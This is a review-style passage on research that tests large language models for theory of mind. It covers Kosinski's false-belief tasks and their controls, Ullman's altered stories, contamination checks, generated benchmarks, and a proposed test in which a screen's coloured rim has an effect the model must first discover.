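In February 2023, Michal Kosinski posted a paper suggesting that theory of mind might have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning to predict text. The newest version of GPT-3 had solved 90% of his false-belief tasks, but the character held a false belief in every task. After criticism from reviewers, he rewrote the stories and added true-belief controls. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 models on 40 of the revised tasks.

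Half of the tasks are about unexpected contents. Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", reads the label and does not look inside. The other half follow the Maxi story. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. Each task has three controls in which the character's belief is true. In the cat story, John sees the move before he leaves, or Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back.

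Each of these four stories also has a reversed version, in which the cat starts in the box. After each of the eight stories, the model completes one sentence about where the cat is and another about where John will look for it. It solves the task only if it gets all 16 completions right.

The reversed versions detect a bias toward a particular word or pairing. A model that answers "basket" because cats often sleep in baskets will be right in one direction and wrong in the other. The controls detect reliance on rules about the plot, as the table shows.

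| What the answer about John goes by | John misses the move | John sees the move | Mark phones John | Mark puts the cat back | Right answers in all eight stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original place | right | wrong | wrong | right | 4 |
| Where the cat is now | wrong | right | right | right | 6 |
| John must be wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 |
| Where John last saw the cat | right | right | wrong | right | 6 |
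| Where John believes the cat is | right | right | right | right | 8 |

Suppose a model always names the original place when the question is about John, but always gives the cat's real location when the question is about the cat. It gets 4 of the 8 completions about John and all 8 about the cat, which is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Under Kosinski's rule, it solves none of the 20 tasks of this type. If it names the original place for the cat as well, it is right about the cat only when Mark puts it back, so it gets 6 out of 16 and again solves none. A model that chose between the two places at random for John and was always right about the cat would solve, on average, one task in 256 (2⁸).

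The phone call matters most because, unlike an ordinary true-belief control, it can detect a model that uses the rule that people look for an object where they last saw it. Unfortunately, this rule is as easy to fix as the previous one, by adding "or where someone has since told them it is".

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks (18 of the 20 about contents and 12 of the 20 about moved objects). ChatGPT-3.5 and the newest GPT-3 solved 20%, and the smaller and older models solved few or none. The GPT-3 model's score on the rewritten tasks fell from 60% to 20% when Kosinski added the controls, so its earlier success had depended largely on the character being wrong in every story.

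Kosinski compares GPT-4's score with that of six-year-old children. The children's score comes from 178 earlier studies, which mostly scored false-belief tasks more leniently, so the comparison is rough and if anything unfair to GPT-4. He also argues that surface patterns are unlikely to produce the right answers across eight closely matched stories. This argument is convincing against any single pattern but less so against several combined, such as answering with the original place if someone acts while John is away, unless someone tells him. Kosinski thinks that recall of similar stories and surface patterns probably explain some of the answers.

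### The Clever Hans study

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from his owner. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) suspected that language models were succeeding in a similar way. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, they tested 15 models on six sets of questions about people's thoughts and feelings.

GPT-4 got 97.5% on Kosinski's original stories about moved objects but failed every item in some altered versions. The newest GPT-3 model scored 87% on Kosinski's first set of stories. The same model scored 21% on ToMi, a computer-generated set that mixes true and false beliefs, even without the harder questions about what one character thinks another believes. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which counted a ToMi story as correct only if the model answered every question about it correctly. The model correctly answered 62% of the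 individual questions about where a character would look.

An example from Shapira and colleagues shows what a shortcut can look like. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal, who is in the same room, moves it to box B. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not witnessed the move, although nothing in the story suggests that she left or looked away. Both the answer and the explanation would fit the Sally–Anne story. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people rarely write down what is obvious, so a story that mentions where someone will look for an object is usually one in which that person is wrong about where it is.

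Their evidence shows that the models' success was fragile, but they also argue that a model that fails even one test does not have theory of mind in general. No group of people would meet that standard, since even the attentive adults in the 2022 study got about one passage in six wrong.

Later models get most false-belief questions right, but some do worse than earlier models on true-belief questions. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* reprints results on a paraphrased version of ToMi for models including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, which all write out their reasoning before they answer.

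| Model | False-belief questions right | True-belief questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |

A model that always named the original place would score 100% on false-belief tests and 0% on true-belief tests, and two of these models come fairly close. Anyone who saw only the false-belief scores would conclude that these models had mastered the task. More reasoning did not reliably improve true-belief scores. Between low and high effort, o1's score rose from 37% to 49%, while o3-mini's fell from 65.5% to 28.5%.

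These models may be responding to the question itself, like the children who suspect a trick in an easy true-belief question. A question about where a character will look nearly always follows a story about a mistake. If the models rely on that pattern, they might be able to track who saw what and still answer a true-belief question incorrectly. But a correct answer to a false-belief question would then be weak evidence that they had tracked anything.

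### Where things stand

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the 192 passages from the 2022 study to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developers had published each model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so the researchers could test whether either affected performance.

In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably with whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The average score was 56.4%, not far above chance, and the best was 74.5%, the same as GPT-3's score in 2022. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points, whereas the amount of training text and further training on instructions made no reliable difference. But larger models did not always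 score higher. The best model had 13 billion parameters and did better than a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, and seven other models, some with about 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%.

The study also tested how well the models account for human answers. If people's answers came entirely from patterns in language that a model has also learned, the model's probabilities should predict those answers, and also knowing whether the character saw the move should not improve the prediction. For all 41 models, it did improve the prediction. The best model's probabilities explained 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages.

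Both people and models chose the original place more often when the final sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". Trott and colleagues suggest that saying someone "thinks" something hints that it may be false. The size of this effect in people was about the middle of the range for models, but the effect of what the character saw was larger in people than in any model. Patterns in language could therefore explain how people respond to the verb, but on this evidence they don't fully explain how people respond to the character's knowledge.

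These results are weak evidence about the leading models, which the study left out. The models it tested also had to complete the sentence at once, without writing out any reasoning. On short stories, the leading models now make few mistakes. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. It tested for the curse of knowledge, the tendency of people who know where an object is to overestimate the chance that an uninformed person will look there. At every level of reasoning effort, GPT-5 gave about 100% to the place where the character believed the object was and 0% to its real location, while the older GPT-4o gave erratic answers.

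*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on 46 kinds of task. The models' average accuracy was between 90% and 100% on most questions of the kinds that earlier test sets covered. It was about 15 percentage points lower for second-order false beliefs (mistakes about what someone else believes) than for ordinary ones.

GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but only 62% on a task about whether someone who has not looked at a thing can know about it. This weakness is more surprising because children usually manage this task before they pass false-belief tests. The inference from not seeing to not knowing is also the first step in working out what Mara believes about the key. A model that gets the false-belief story right but this inference wrong may not be using the inference to answer the story. However, GPT-5.1 was told to answer without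 any reasoning, which may have made the task harder.

Models still fall well short of people on longer tests. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.6% on a test about several people acting and talking, compared with 93.5% for people. On a test about conversations that some participants miss, it scored 40.5%, compared with 87.5% for people. When a model translated each story into a formal list of events and an ordinary program worked out the state of the world after each event, Claude's scores rose to 88.6% and 79.3%.

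Yi and colleagues conclude that such tests mostly measure how well a model keeps track of a complicated story. The low scores are therefore weaker evidence against belief attribution than they appear, and high scores are weaker evidence for it. The program records which characters have seen each object and heard each remark. To answer correctly, a model that can consult such a record needs only a rule about where people last saw or heard of a thing.

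In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues compared models with 251 people using games against a computer program instead of stories. In one game, the player was an employee who repeatedly chose whether to work or shirk. The program played the employer, chose whether to inspect, and adapted to the employee's choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in this game, and it did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication.

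GPT-5 could not have relied on a stock plot here. However, the opponents were programs with no beliefs to attribute, so a player could succeed by learning how the opponent's choices depended on the player's own. Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the participants' choices to see how many steps ahead they reasoned. This is more informative than a score, but "if I shirk now, it will inspect next time" is still a prediction about behaviour, and would be a behavioural abstraction in Povinelli and Vonk's sense.

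### Cues in the story of Mara and the key

The story in which Otto moves Mara's key from the tin to the box contains several features that could lead a model to answer "the tin".

| Cue | How it appears in the story | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Stock plot | "Mara puts a key in a tin and leaves. Otto moves it to a box. Mara returns." | Use the same people and events, but let Mara watch the move before she leaves |
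| The verb "thinks" | "Mara thinks the key is in the …" | Use the verb in true-belief stories as well, and compare it with "Mara looks for the key in the …" |
| "While she is out" | "While she is out, Otto moves the key to a box." | Keep the phrase in a story where Mara knows: "While she is out, Otto waters the plants" |
| Order of the places | "Mara puts the key in the tin. Otto moves it to the box." | Name both places beforehand, in either order, and vary which comes last |
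| Number of mentions | "Otto takes the key out of the tin and puts it in the box," after "Mara puts the key in the tin" | Name each place equally often |

Most of these controls leave the cue in the text but stop it from predicting the answer. A model may still respond to the word "thinks", as the 2022 and 2026 studies found, but if the word appears equally often in true-belief and false-belief stories, a model that relies on it will get only 50% of answers right. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the verb's effect did not change later in training, even though performance in other conditions improved. So more training does not necessarily make a model ignore a cue.

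The phrase "while she is out" is harder to rule out as a cue, because the story has to convey that Mara missed the move. Kosinski handles this by keeping "While John is away" and then having Mark phone John to tell him about the move, which changes the right answer. GPT-4 solved 12 tasks of this type, which it could not have done by relying on the phrase alone.

His cat story also shows how easy it is to include a cue by accident. It mentions the original place four times and the new place three times. Swapping the basket and the box does not remove this cue, because the original place is still mentioned four times. In the version where John sees the move, the counts stay the same but the right answer changes, so a model that chose the place mentioned most often would get it wrong.

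*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) shows how much such a cue can raise a score. In its questions about what one character thinks another believes, the answer is a colour. A model with three billion parameters scored 94% when the text mentioned only one colour, which it could simply copy. With two colours in the text, its score fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing between them. The test also randomises the order of the clauses, so a model can't score well by always repeating the last colour.

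Removing the cues one at a time still leaves combinations of them that a model could use. To make each cue useless regardless of the others, an experimenter has to write a version of the story for every combination of cues, so each cue with two values doubles the number of versions. The 2022 study varied four features and needed 16 versions of each story. Adding "while he is away" as a fifth would take 32.

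### Has the model seen the test before?

Balancing the cues does not help if the model learned the answers in training. Researchers usually guard against this contamination by writing new items. For Kosinski's study, an assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021. The developers had collected the models' training data before September 2021, so it is very unlikely to have contained copies of the stories.

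The 2026 study reused the published passages from 2022, and some of the newer models could have been trained on them. That training would have raised their scores, so it does not explain why they did so poorly.

A second check is to search the training data for the test items, which outsiders can do only when that data is public, as it is for OLMo 2. A search for matching text can find copies, but it easily misses a paraphrase with different names and objects.

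Shapira and colleagues tried a third method that does not require access to the models' training data. SocialIQa, a large set of questions about social situations, has a second set of test questions that its makers have kept secret. A model that had memorised the public questions should do better on them than on the secret ones. Shapira and colleagues drew 11 samples of 100 questions from each set and found no significant difference for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They call the result inconclusive and note that the models may have learned from similar examples, which would help with both sets equally.

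Researchers can also compare old tests with new ones. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study by James Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 matched people on previously published false-belief tasks. When another team wrote new theory-of-mind tasks, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people. Contamination would explain the difference, but so would harder questions. Researchers often write new tests because models have become too good at the old ones.

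The CogToM questions are new, but GPT-5.1 wrote first drafts of many of them, and the researchers revised or discarded questions on which its answers differed from those of human annotators. This may have given GPT-5.1 an advantage over the other models, which makes its low score of 62% on questions about seeing and knowing harder to dismiss.

Having seen test questions in training does not guarantee that a model will answer them correctly. Shapira and colleagues used six sets of questions, one of which came from a public collection called BIG-bench. They report that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test questions from BIG-bench. GPT-4 scored 43% on that set, below the 63% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer.

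None of these checks can detect when a model has never seen a particular story but has seen thousands with the same plot. Kosinski thinks that such exposure is unavoidable and doesn't regard it as a flaw. Children seem to learn about minds partly from stories about people who are mistaken, and he expects language models to do the same.

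## What happens when the familiar story is changed?

If a model has learned the stock plot of a false-belief story, it should answer incorrectly when one new detail reverses the correct answer and the rest of the story stays the same. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tried eight such details on GPT-3.5, his name for the GPT-3 model that had done best in Kosinski's first study.

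### Eight small changes

Ullman started from two of Kosinski's stories that the model had got right. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away. Ullman changed each story in four ways, so that the person in question should no longer be mistaken. The model then completed a sentence about what that person believes. It also completed a second sentence, which in the popcorn story was about what Sam, who is delighted to have found the bag, loves eating, and in the cat story was about where the person will look for the cat. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer.

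| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Belief | Eating or looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is "made of transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside" | chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read, and only looks at the label | chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn and to ignore the label, and Sam believes her friend | chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87% | 63% |
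| The basket becomes a glass chest, and the box is transparent plastic | chest | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the basket and later on the box, and John looks around the room | basket | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat to the box, and John believes him | basket | 97% | 94% |
| John and Mark both come back, and the questions are about Mark | basket | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer on 15 of the 16 questions. The exception was the question about what Sam loves eating when the bag is transparent. Ullman first reported an error there too, but his prompt contained an extra space before one sentence. That space alone made "chocolate" the more likely answer, which is hard to explain if the model was inferring what Sam could see.

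The model still made the error about the transparent containers when he added that John looks carefully around the room. It also failed a version in which the containers were opaque but the cat's tail stuck out of the box.

The change in the last row is the most informative, because it involves no glass, phone call or friend. Mark put the cat in the box himself, yet the model gave a probability of almost 1 that he thinks it is in the basket. Ullman suspected that the model had learned a pattern from many stories like Sally–Anne, in which people look for a thing where it isn't.

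One habit of this kind could produce all eight errors, so they are not eight independent pieces of evidence. A model could also get the altered stories right by ignoring the characters and reporting what is in the bag or where the cat is. The only exception is when Sam cannot read, which leaves her belief open. The altered stories are therefore informative only alongside the originals, where that strategy fails.

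### Which step went wrong?

A model could fail these stories for reasons that have little to do with belief. To answer correctly about the transparent bag, it has to infer that Sam looks at the bag when she reads the label, that she sees through the plastic, that she recognises the popcorn, and that she believes what she sees rather than the label. If it misses any of the first three, it would naturally conclude that she believes the bag contains chocolate. A model that attributes beliefs but does not infer that Sam has seen the popcorn would give the same wrong answer as a model that has learned to repeat the label, and might give it with equal confidence.

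Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, used 14 stories about transparent containers to find the faulty step. In one, a container of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted to have found the container, and the model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each story 20 times. Pi and colleagues then added the missing steps one at a time.

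| Wording | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
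| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%. Spelling out what "transparent" means made no difference. Adding that Anna looks at the container helped, but both models still did worse than guessing. GPT-4 did well only when the story had her recognise what is inside. The last two rows show that an extra sentence after the label and a verb about Anna's mind each seem to help somewhat, but neither alone explains the improvement.

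Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 fails to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. They also think the model does more than match superficial patterns, because the repaired stories are no more like the usual false-belief story than the unrepaired ones are.

The second conclusion is less secure. Once the story includes the fact that Anna recognises the contents, the model has very little left to infer. GPT-4 could use this fact when the experimenters supplied it, but a test of theory of mind should show whether the model can infer it. Pi and colleagues call such inferences arguably crucial parts of theory of mind. GPT-5.1's low score on questions about seeing and knowing suggests that some later models have trouble with nearly the same inference.

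GPT-4 did no better when the story mentioned that anyone could see inside the bag, so its main difficulty was probably not in recognizing that people can see through a transparent bag. The table therefore does not fit very well with Keller and Eisenmann's explanation that language models make these errors because they learn from text and have never seen such a bag.

Hu and colleagues point to an experiment by Strachan and colleagues in which people also did worse after changes of this kind, though still better than the models. Adults certainly have a theory of mind and still sometimes fail, so neither a model's success on the original story nor its failure on a changed one settles whether it has a theory of mind.

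Some of the changes make a wrong answer harder to excuse. When a friend tells Sam about the popcorn, the model needs no knowledge of plastic or eyesight, because the story includes the fact that Sam believes her friend. But the order of events may matter. Ullman has Sam read the label last and found that this order strongly affected the answer.

In one control Kosinski later added for the same bag, a cousin phones Sam after she has read the label, and GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time. A model that relied on whatever information came last would get that version right and Ullman's wrong. Another of his controls is better evidence because the misleading label comes last. Sam opens the bag, looks inside and then reads the label, and GPT-4 answered "popcorn" 88.5% of the time.

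### The same changes in newer models

Ullman expected that later models might pass his variations. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* repeats the test with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and Anthropic's Claude. Because the original stories had been public since 2023, the researchers wrote a new one for each of the eight changes. They report scores for seven. For example, a shoe box labeled "nike shoes" holds toys, and a flower replaces the cat. A model got full marks only if its answer and its reasoning were both right, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself.

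| Change | Average of the four models, with reasoning | Claude without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Character cannot read | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trusted friend explains | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Character wrote the label | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Transparent bag and aquarium | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Flower is on the containers, not in them | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Other character phones | 1.00 | 0.75 |

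Most of the errors that GPT-3.5 made have gone, but nearly every model failed on two of the changes. The researchers suggest that those two require the reader to picture the scene. However, the see-through shoe box also requires this, and the models did well on it. One difference is that the shoe-box story includes the words "so you can see what is inside", while the reader of the aquarium story has to work this out.

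The story about the flower on top of a chest is a doubtful test. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question is asked. The new version omits this and ends with a boy called Adu coming in, unaware of what happened while he was away, so someone could reasonably answer that he still thinks the flower is where he left it. But Claude seems to have made its error for a different reason. The summary of its reasoning describes the story as "a classic false belief task" and does not mention whether Adu could see the flower. Such summaries do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, but this one is what we would expect from a model that had recognised the plot.

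Developers may also have trained the newer models on published failures. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a test, and compare it with filling the gaps in a multiplication table. They recommend testing open models that no longer change, because new items help only until someone submits them to a commercial model that its developer keeps updating. Training away probably doesn't fully explain the newer models' results here, because Ullman published all his stories together, and a model that had simply learned from his paper should have improved on the transparent containers as well.

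The researchers who ran the retest think that reasoning makes models more reliable at using an ability they already had. In their example, a man called Jake had put toys in a box and labelled it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, answering without reasoning, said Jake would believe the box held shoes because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it corrected its answer. Claude may have had the ability and failed to use it the first time, though the question "Why?" may also have suggested that the first answer was wrong.

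### Further from the stock story

All these changes keep most of the original plot. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues gradually moved away from it. They gave 11 models the original Sally–Anne tests, versions with different names and objects, and new stories that kept only the underlying idea. For comparison, 37 children aged seven and eight took the tests on a screen. Models and children also had to explain their answers, and the explanation counted for two-thirds of the score.

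Most of the larger models did better than the children on ordinary false beliefs. On second-order false beliefs, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still did better than the children when the story was familiar, but much worse when it was new.

The children scored low, averaging 0.45 out of 1 for ordinary false beliefs and 0.225 for second-order ones, partly because they had to read the stories and type their explanations. A score well below 0.225 is therefore poor, but it apparently comes from a single story, since the tests had three stories for each kind of belief, one at each distance from the original.

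*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* also reports results on these tests for models from 2025. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 got full marks, and Grok-3-mini made one mistake, when it merged what two characters knew. The 2023 materials were online by then, so the newer models may have done better partly because they had seen them in training.

On a test of lies, jokes, sarcasm and other non-literal speech, the larger models scored almost the same on new stories as on familiar ones. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that books and online forums are full of such speech, but that text gives models less practice in reasoning about how people act in physical situations.

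Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, went further by having a program write the stories. Each story is a sequence of actions, such as entering a room, moving an apple, salting it or telling someone about it in private. After every action, the program updates a record of where things are, what each character knows and what each thinks the others know. The correct answers come from this record. A character can also watch in secret or be distracted by a phone, so the others are wrong about who saw what.

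The program, called ExploreToM, then searches for stories that a particular model gets wrong. It extends a partial story *s* by a few actions at a time and gives priority to the versions with the lowest value of

*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

where *g*(*s*) is the proportion of questions about the story so far that the model answers correctly. The second term, *h*(*s*), is a small penalty for partial stories that are unlikely to end up with the required number of people and events.

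In the hardest of 18 groups of stories, GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions correctly, and in another group Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered none correctly. A human check of 100 answers agreed with the program on 99, so bad questions do not explain these scores. The stories came from a search for failures, however, so the scores do not show how often a model fails on ordinary stories. GPT-4o scored 61% on a random sample of 1,000 questions about the stories found for it, including second-order questions that the search had not targeted.

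More surprisingly, the models did worse when the characters' beliefs did not differ. GPT-4o scored 58% on questions whose answer depends on which character the question is about, but only 37% on questions whose answer is the same for every character. Sclar and colleagues infer that models have trouble tracking what has happened, which they need to do before they can track beliefs. Another possibility, suggested by the reasoning models' true-belief scores, is that the models tend to answer as if somebody is mistaken, which would make them do worst when everybody is right.

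Sclar and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on about 80,000 examples from the program. Its score on the computer-generated ToMi stories rose from 68% to 95%, but its score on a test with long conversations stayed below 1%. They blame the length of the conversations, since the training examples were short. The gain on ToMi is hard to interpret, because the program can produce every kind of action that ToMi uses. Ullman had declined to provide a generator for his variations because a developer could train a model on its output until the model passed, and nobody would know what the model had learned.

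### Must we credit the model or give up the test?

In Ullman's paraphrase, Kosinski's first paper presented a dilemma. Either the standard tests are valid and we should concede that models that pass them have a theory of mind, or the models do not have one and psychologists must re-examine and perhaps abandon the tests. Kosinski chose the first option. In the later version of his paper, he presents the first option as a possibility to explore, and adds that people who reject it may still find it important that machines behave as if they had a theory of mind.

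Ullman's first answer was that GPT-3.5 did not really pass, but this answer has become weaker as newer models have solved most of the altered stories. His second answer, which does not depend on any model's score, is that a test can be valid for people and not for models because we judge minds partly by what we know about how they produce their behaviour. We can ignore a recorded voice that wishes us a nice day when a sensor triggers it, but it would be rude to ignore a person who says the same thing. We also know that a child has had far less input than a language model, and we have reason to think that children are built differently.

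van Duijn and colleagues supply what may be a better reason. Decades of research have shown that people who do well on these tests also tend to have better social abilities in daily life, which is why a few short stories can stand in for something much broader. For language models, this research has barely begun. So Kosinski's dilemma fails, just as a robot programmed to pass the mirror test would not oblige us to give up that test for children.

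However, Ullman's position allows a sceptic to keep doubting a model whatever it answers, much as the last step of Povinelli's check does with apes. To avoid this, the sceptic has to specify what other evidence would count. For Ullman, that would be evidence about the process behind the answers.

He also argues that a few failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine solves a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails at 213 × 261, we should suspect that it has memorised answers, rather than give it a score of 99%. But many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. A failure is strong evidence of memorisation only if the new problem is no harder than the old ones for someone who has the skill.

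Hu and colleagues, including Ullman, later made this point about theory-of-mind tests. Altered stories tend to be longer, have more characters or require some physics, so a model can fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Developmental psychologists have had the same problem with children, who sometimes pass simplified tests years before they pass the standard ones. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the extra demands of each test, include controls for them and measure human performance instead of assuming it is perfect. They accept that a developer may want the hardest test available for a product that could hurt its users by misreading them, but they want research into what models can do to use tests that isolate the ability being tested.

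They add that putting a test into words creates its own demands. Someone watching a puppet show can ignore most of what is in view, but a reader assumes that a writer mentions things for a reason. If the writer mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is inside a transparent bag, a reader may conclude that she will have to rely on the label. Even Ullman's version has a mild form of this problem, because Sam reads the label although she can already see the popcorn. Training models to be helpful may make them especially likely to treat such details as important.

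### Familiar cues in an unfamiliar combination

None of these changes meets the two conditions of the novel-setting test: the cue must be arbitrary, and the subject must have no experience of how others behave in connection with it. A transparent bag with a misleading label is unusual in a story, but novels and news reports often describe people seeing things through windows, in jars and in display cases, and then reacting to them. A model could learn from such passages that people act on what is behind glass, without representing what anyone sees.

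The word "transparent" is therefore more like a familiar sheet of glass than a red bucket whose effect on sight a chimpanzee has to discover for itself. People who cannot read and friends who phone with news are just as familiar. Even the program-generated stories consist of ordinary actions in an unusual order.

A model that passed all of these tests could still be relying on behaviour alone. A failure is hard to explain on either account, because even a model with behavioural abstractions as general as those Povinelli and Vonk credited to chimpanzees should solve the story about a cat in a glass chest. GPT-3.5 did not, so whatever it used on the original stories was probably narrower than either account implies. The newer models solve most of the altered stories, and they could be using beliefs or a broader set of regularities about behaviour.

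## How could the novel-setting test be given to a language model?

Nobody seems to have published a goggles test for language models, or for vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text. Non-exhaustive searches of preprints and the wider web in late 2026 found none. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) give a reason to want one in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*. Tests designed for people can overestimate or underestimate an AI system's abilities, and researchers who study animals have dealt with the same problem for decades.

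Some AI researchers have borrowed the food-competition experiments. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) gave artificial agents the subordinate chimpanzee's problem, partly because getting food is an easy goal to program. In *The SocialAI School* (2023), a trained agent had to decide whether to eat an apple that a peer might be able to see. It did better than an agent that could not perceive the peer, so it was using the peer's position and direction of gaze. But it learned to do this by training with the peer, which Povinelli and Vonk's second condition rules out. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (2026) gives vision-language models a related problem, in which they have to take account of which blocks another person can see.

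### A game about who knows what

The closest published test for language models is a text game from Ackerman (2026), *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*. Ackerman wanted a task that a model could not pass by imitating stories, so he made models act on what they and others know instead of describing it. The model is player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. The players start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. They put objects into the containers, move them, leave and sometimes return. The game then announces that one player will have to name what is in a particular container, and that a correct answer will earn that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can ask someone what the container holds, tell someone, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point.

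| Who must answer | What differs between scenarios | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It stayed in the room, or it left while others stayed | Pass if it stayed, ask B if it left |
| B | B stayed in the room, or B left before someone changed the contents | Pass if B stayed, tell B if B left |
| B | B has left with a belief that is still true, or one that has become false | Pass if it is true, tell B if it is false |
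| A teammate or an opponent | Which side the uninformed player is on | Help a teammate, but pass or lie to an opponent |

Ackerman gave 26 scenarios ten times each to 28 models released since May 2024, and once each to ten people, who did well on all four tasks. A model that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50%. Without written reasoning, the most recent models matched people at tracking what others know. Ackerman reports that models older than GPT-5 failed at everything without reasoning, although his table shows GPT-4o scoring about 90% on whether the teammate knows. Without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at tracking its own knowledge. With reasoning, the best models got nearly everything right.

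He then ran two controls, both without reasoning, on models that had at least partly succeeded. In one, a list of what each player knows or believes replaced the story. In the other, the story stayed the same but the model answered a direct question instead of choosing an action.

| What the model must work out | Ordinary game | Knowledge listed | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it knows the contents itself | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |
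| Whether B knows the contents | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether B's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

The last figure comes from asking what B believes in the false-belief scenarios only.

The game's scoring may explain part of the poor result in the first row. Suppose the model has left the room and assigns probability *p* to the object still being where it was. Passing earns *p* points on average. Asking B earns one point minus a half-point penalty, so it is better than passing only if *p* is below 0.5. A model that allowed for its information being out of date, but judged that the apple was probably still in the box, would do better to pass, and Ackerman would count that as a failure. The direct question, whether the model knew for certain what the container held, avoids this problem. Models still averaged only 61.5% on it, so the weakness seems real.

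One example of DeepSeek R1's written reasoning suggests where the weakness might come from. R1 quoted the rule that the text would not describe events in the room while R1 was outside, then concluded that nothing had happened because the text had not described anything. Readers can usually trust a story's narrator to mention what matters, and R1 seems to have treated the game as a story instead of as a place where it was a player with limited information. This is a bad sign for a novel-setting test, where the model must first notice what information it did not receive.

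Ackerman's game partly meets Povinelli's demand. Its wording is unfamiliar. Ackerman searched about 4.6 trillion tokens of public training text for twelve phrases from the game and found no instances of six. Models that had succeeded also did worse when a scenario included more changes in what someone knew, but not when it merely included more events. This suggests that they were tracking something related to knowledge.

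However, the cue is whether a player is in the room, which is neither arbitrary nor new. The phrase "leaves the room" occurs 192,211 times in the largest of the four collections that Ackerman searched. The model also doesn't have to discover what the cue does, because the rules state that players in the room are "aware of anything that happens in the room". A model could get the scenarios about B right by tracking who was present when an object last moved, which is a fact about behaviour.

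### Screens with coloured rims

The following design illustrates how a test might meet both of Povinelli and Vonk's conditions, but nobody has run it.

In the self-experience phase, the model plays eight rounds in a text environment. In each round, the text places the model behind a screen with a red or blue rim and puts a card on a table on the far side. With one colour, the text also gives the card's name, such as "heron", and with the other it doesn't. The model has to choose the card's name from a list of eight and is then told whether it was right. It gets four rounds with each colour, in random order. The experimenters toss a coin beforehand to decide which colour reveals the name. The text never uses the words "see", "opaque" or "transparent".

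The test story follows in the same prompt. Mara puts a key in the tin. She goes behind the screen with the red rim and faces the table. Otto moves the key from the tin to the box. Mara comes back to fetch the key. Which does she go to first, the tin or the box?

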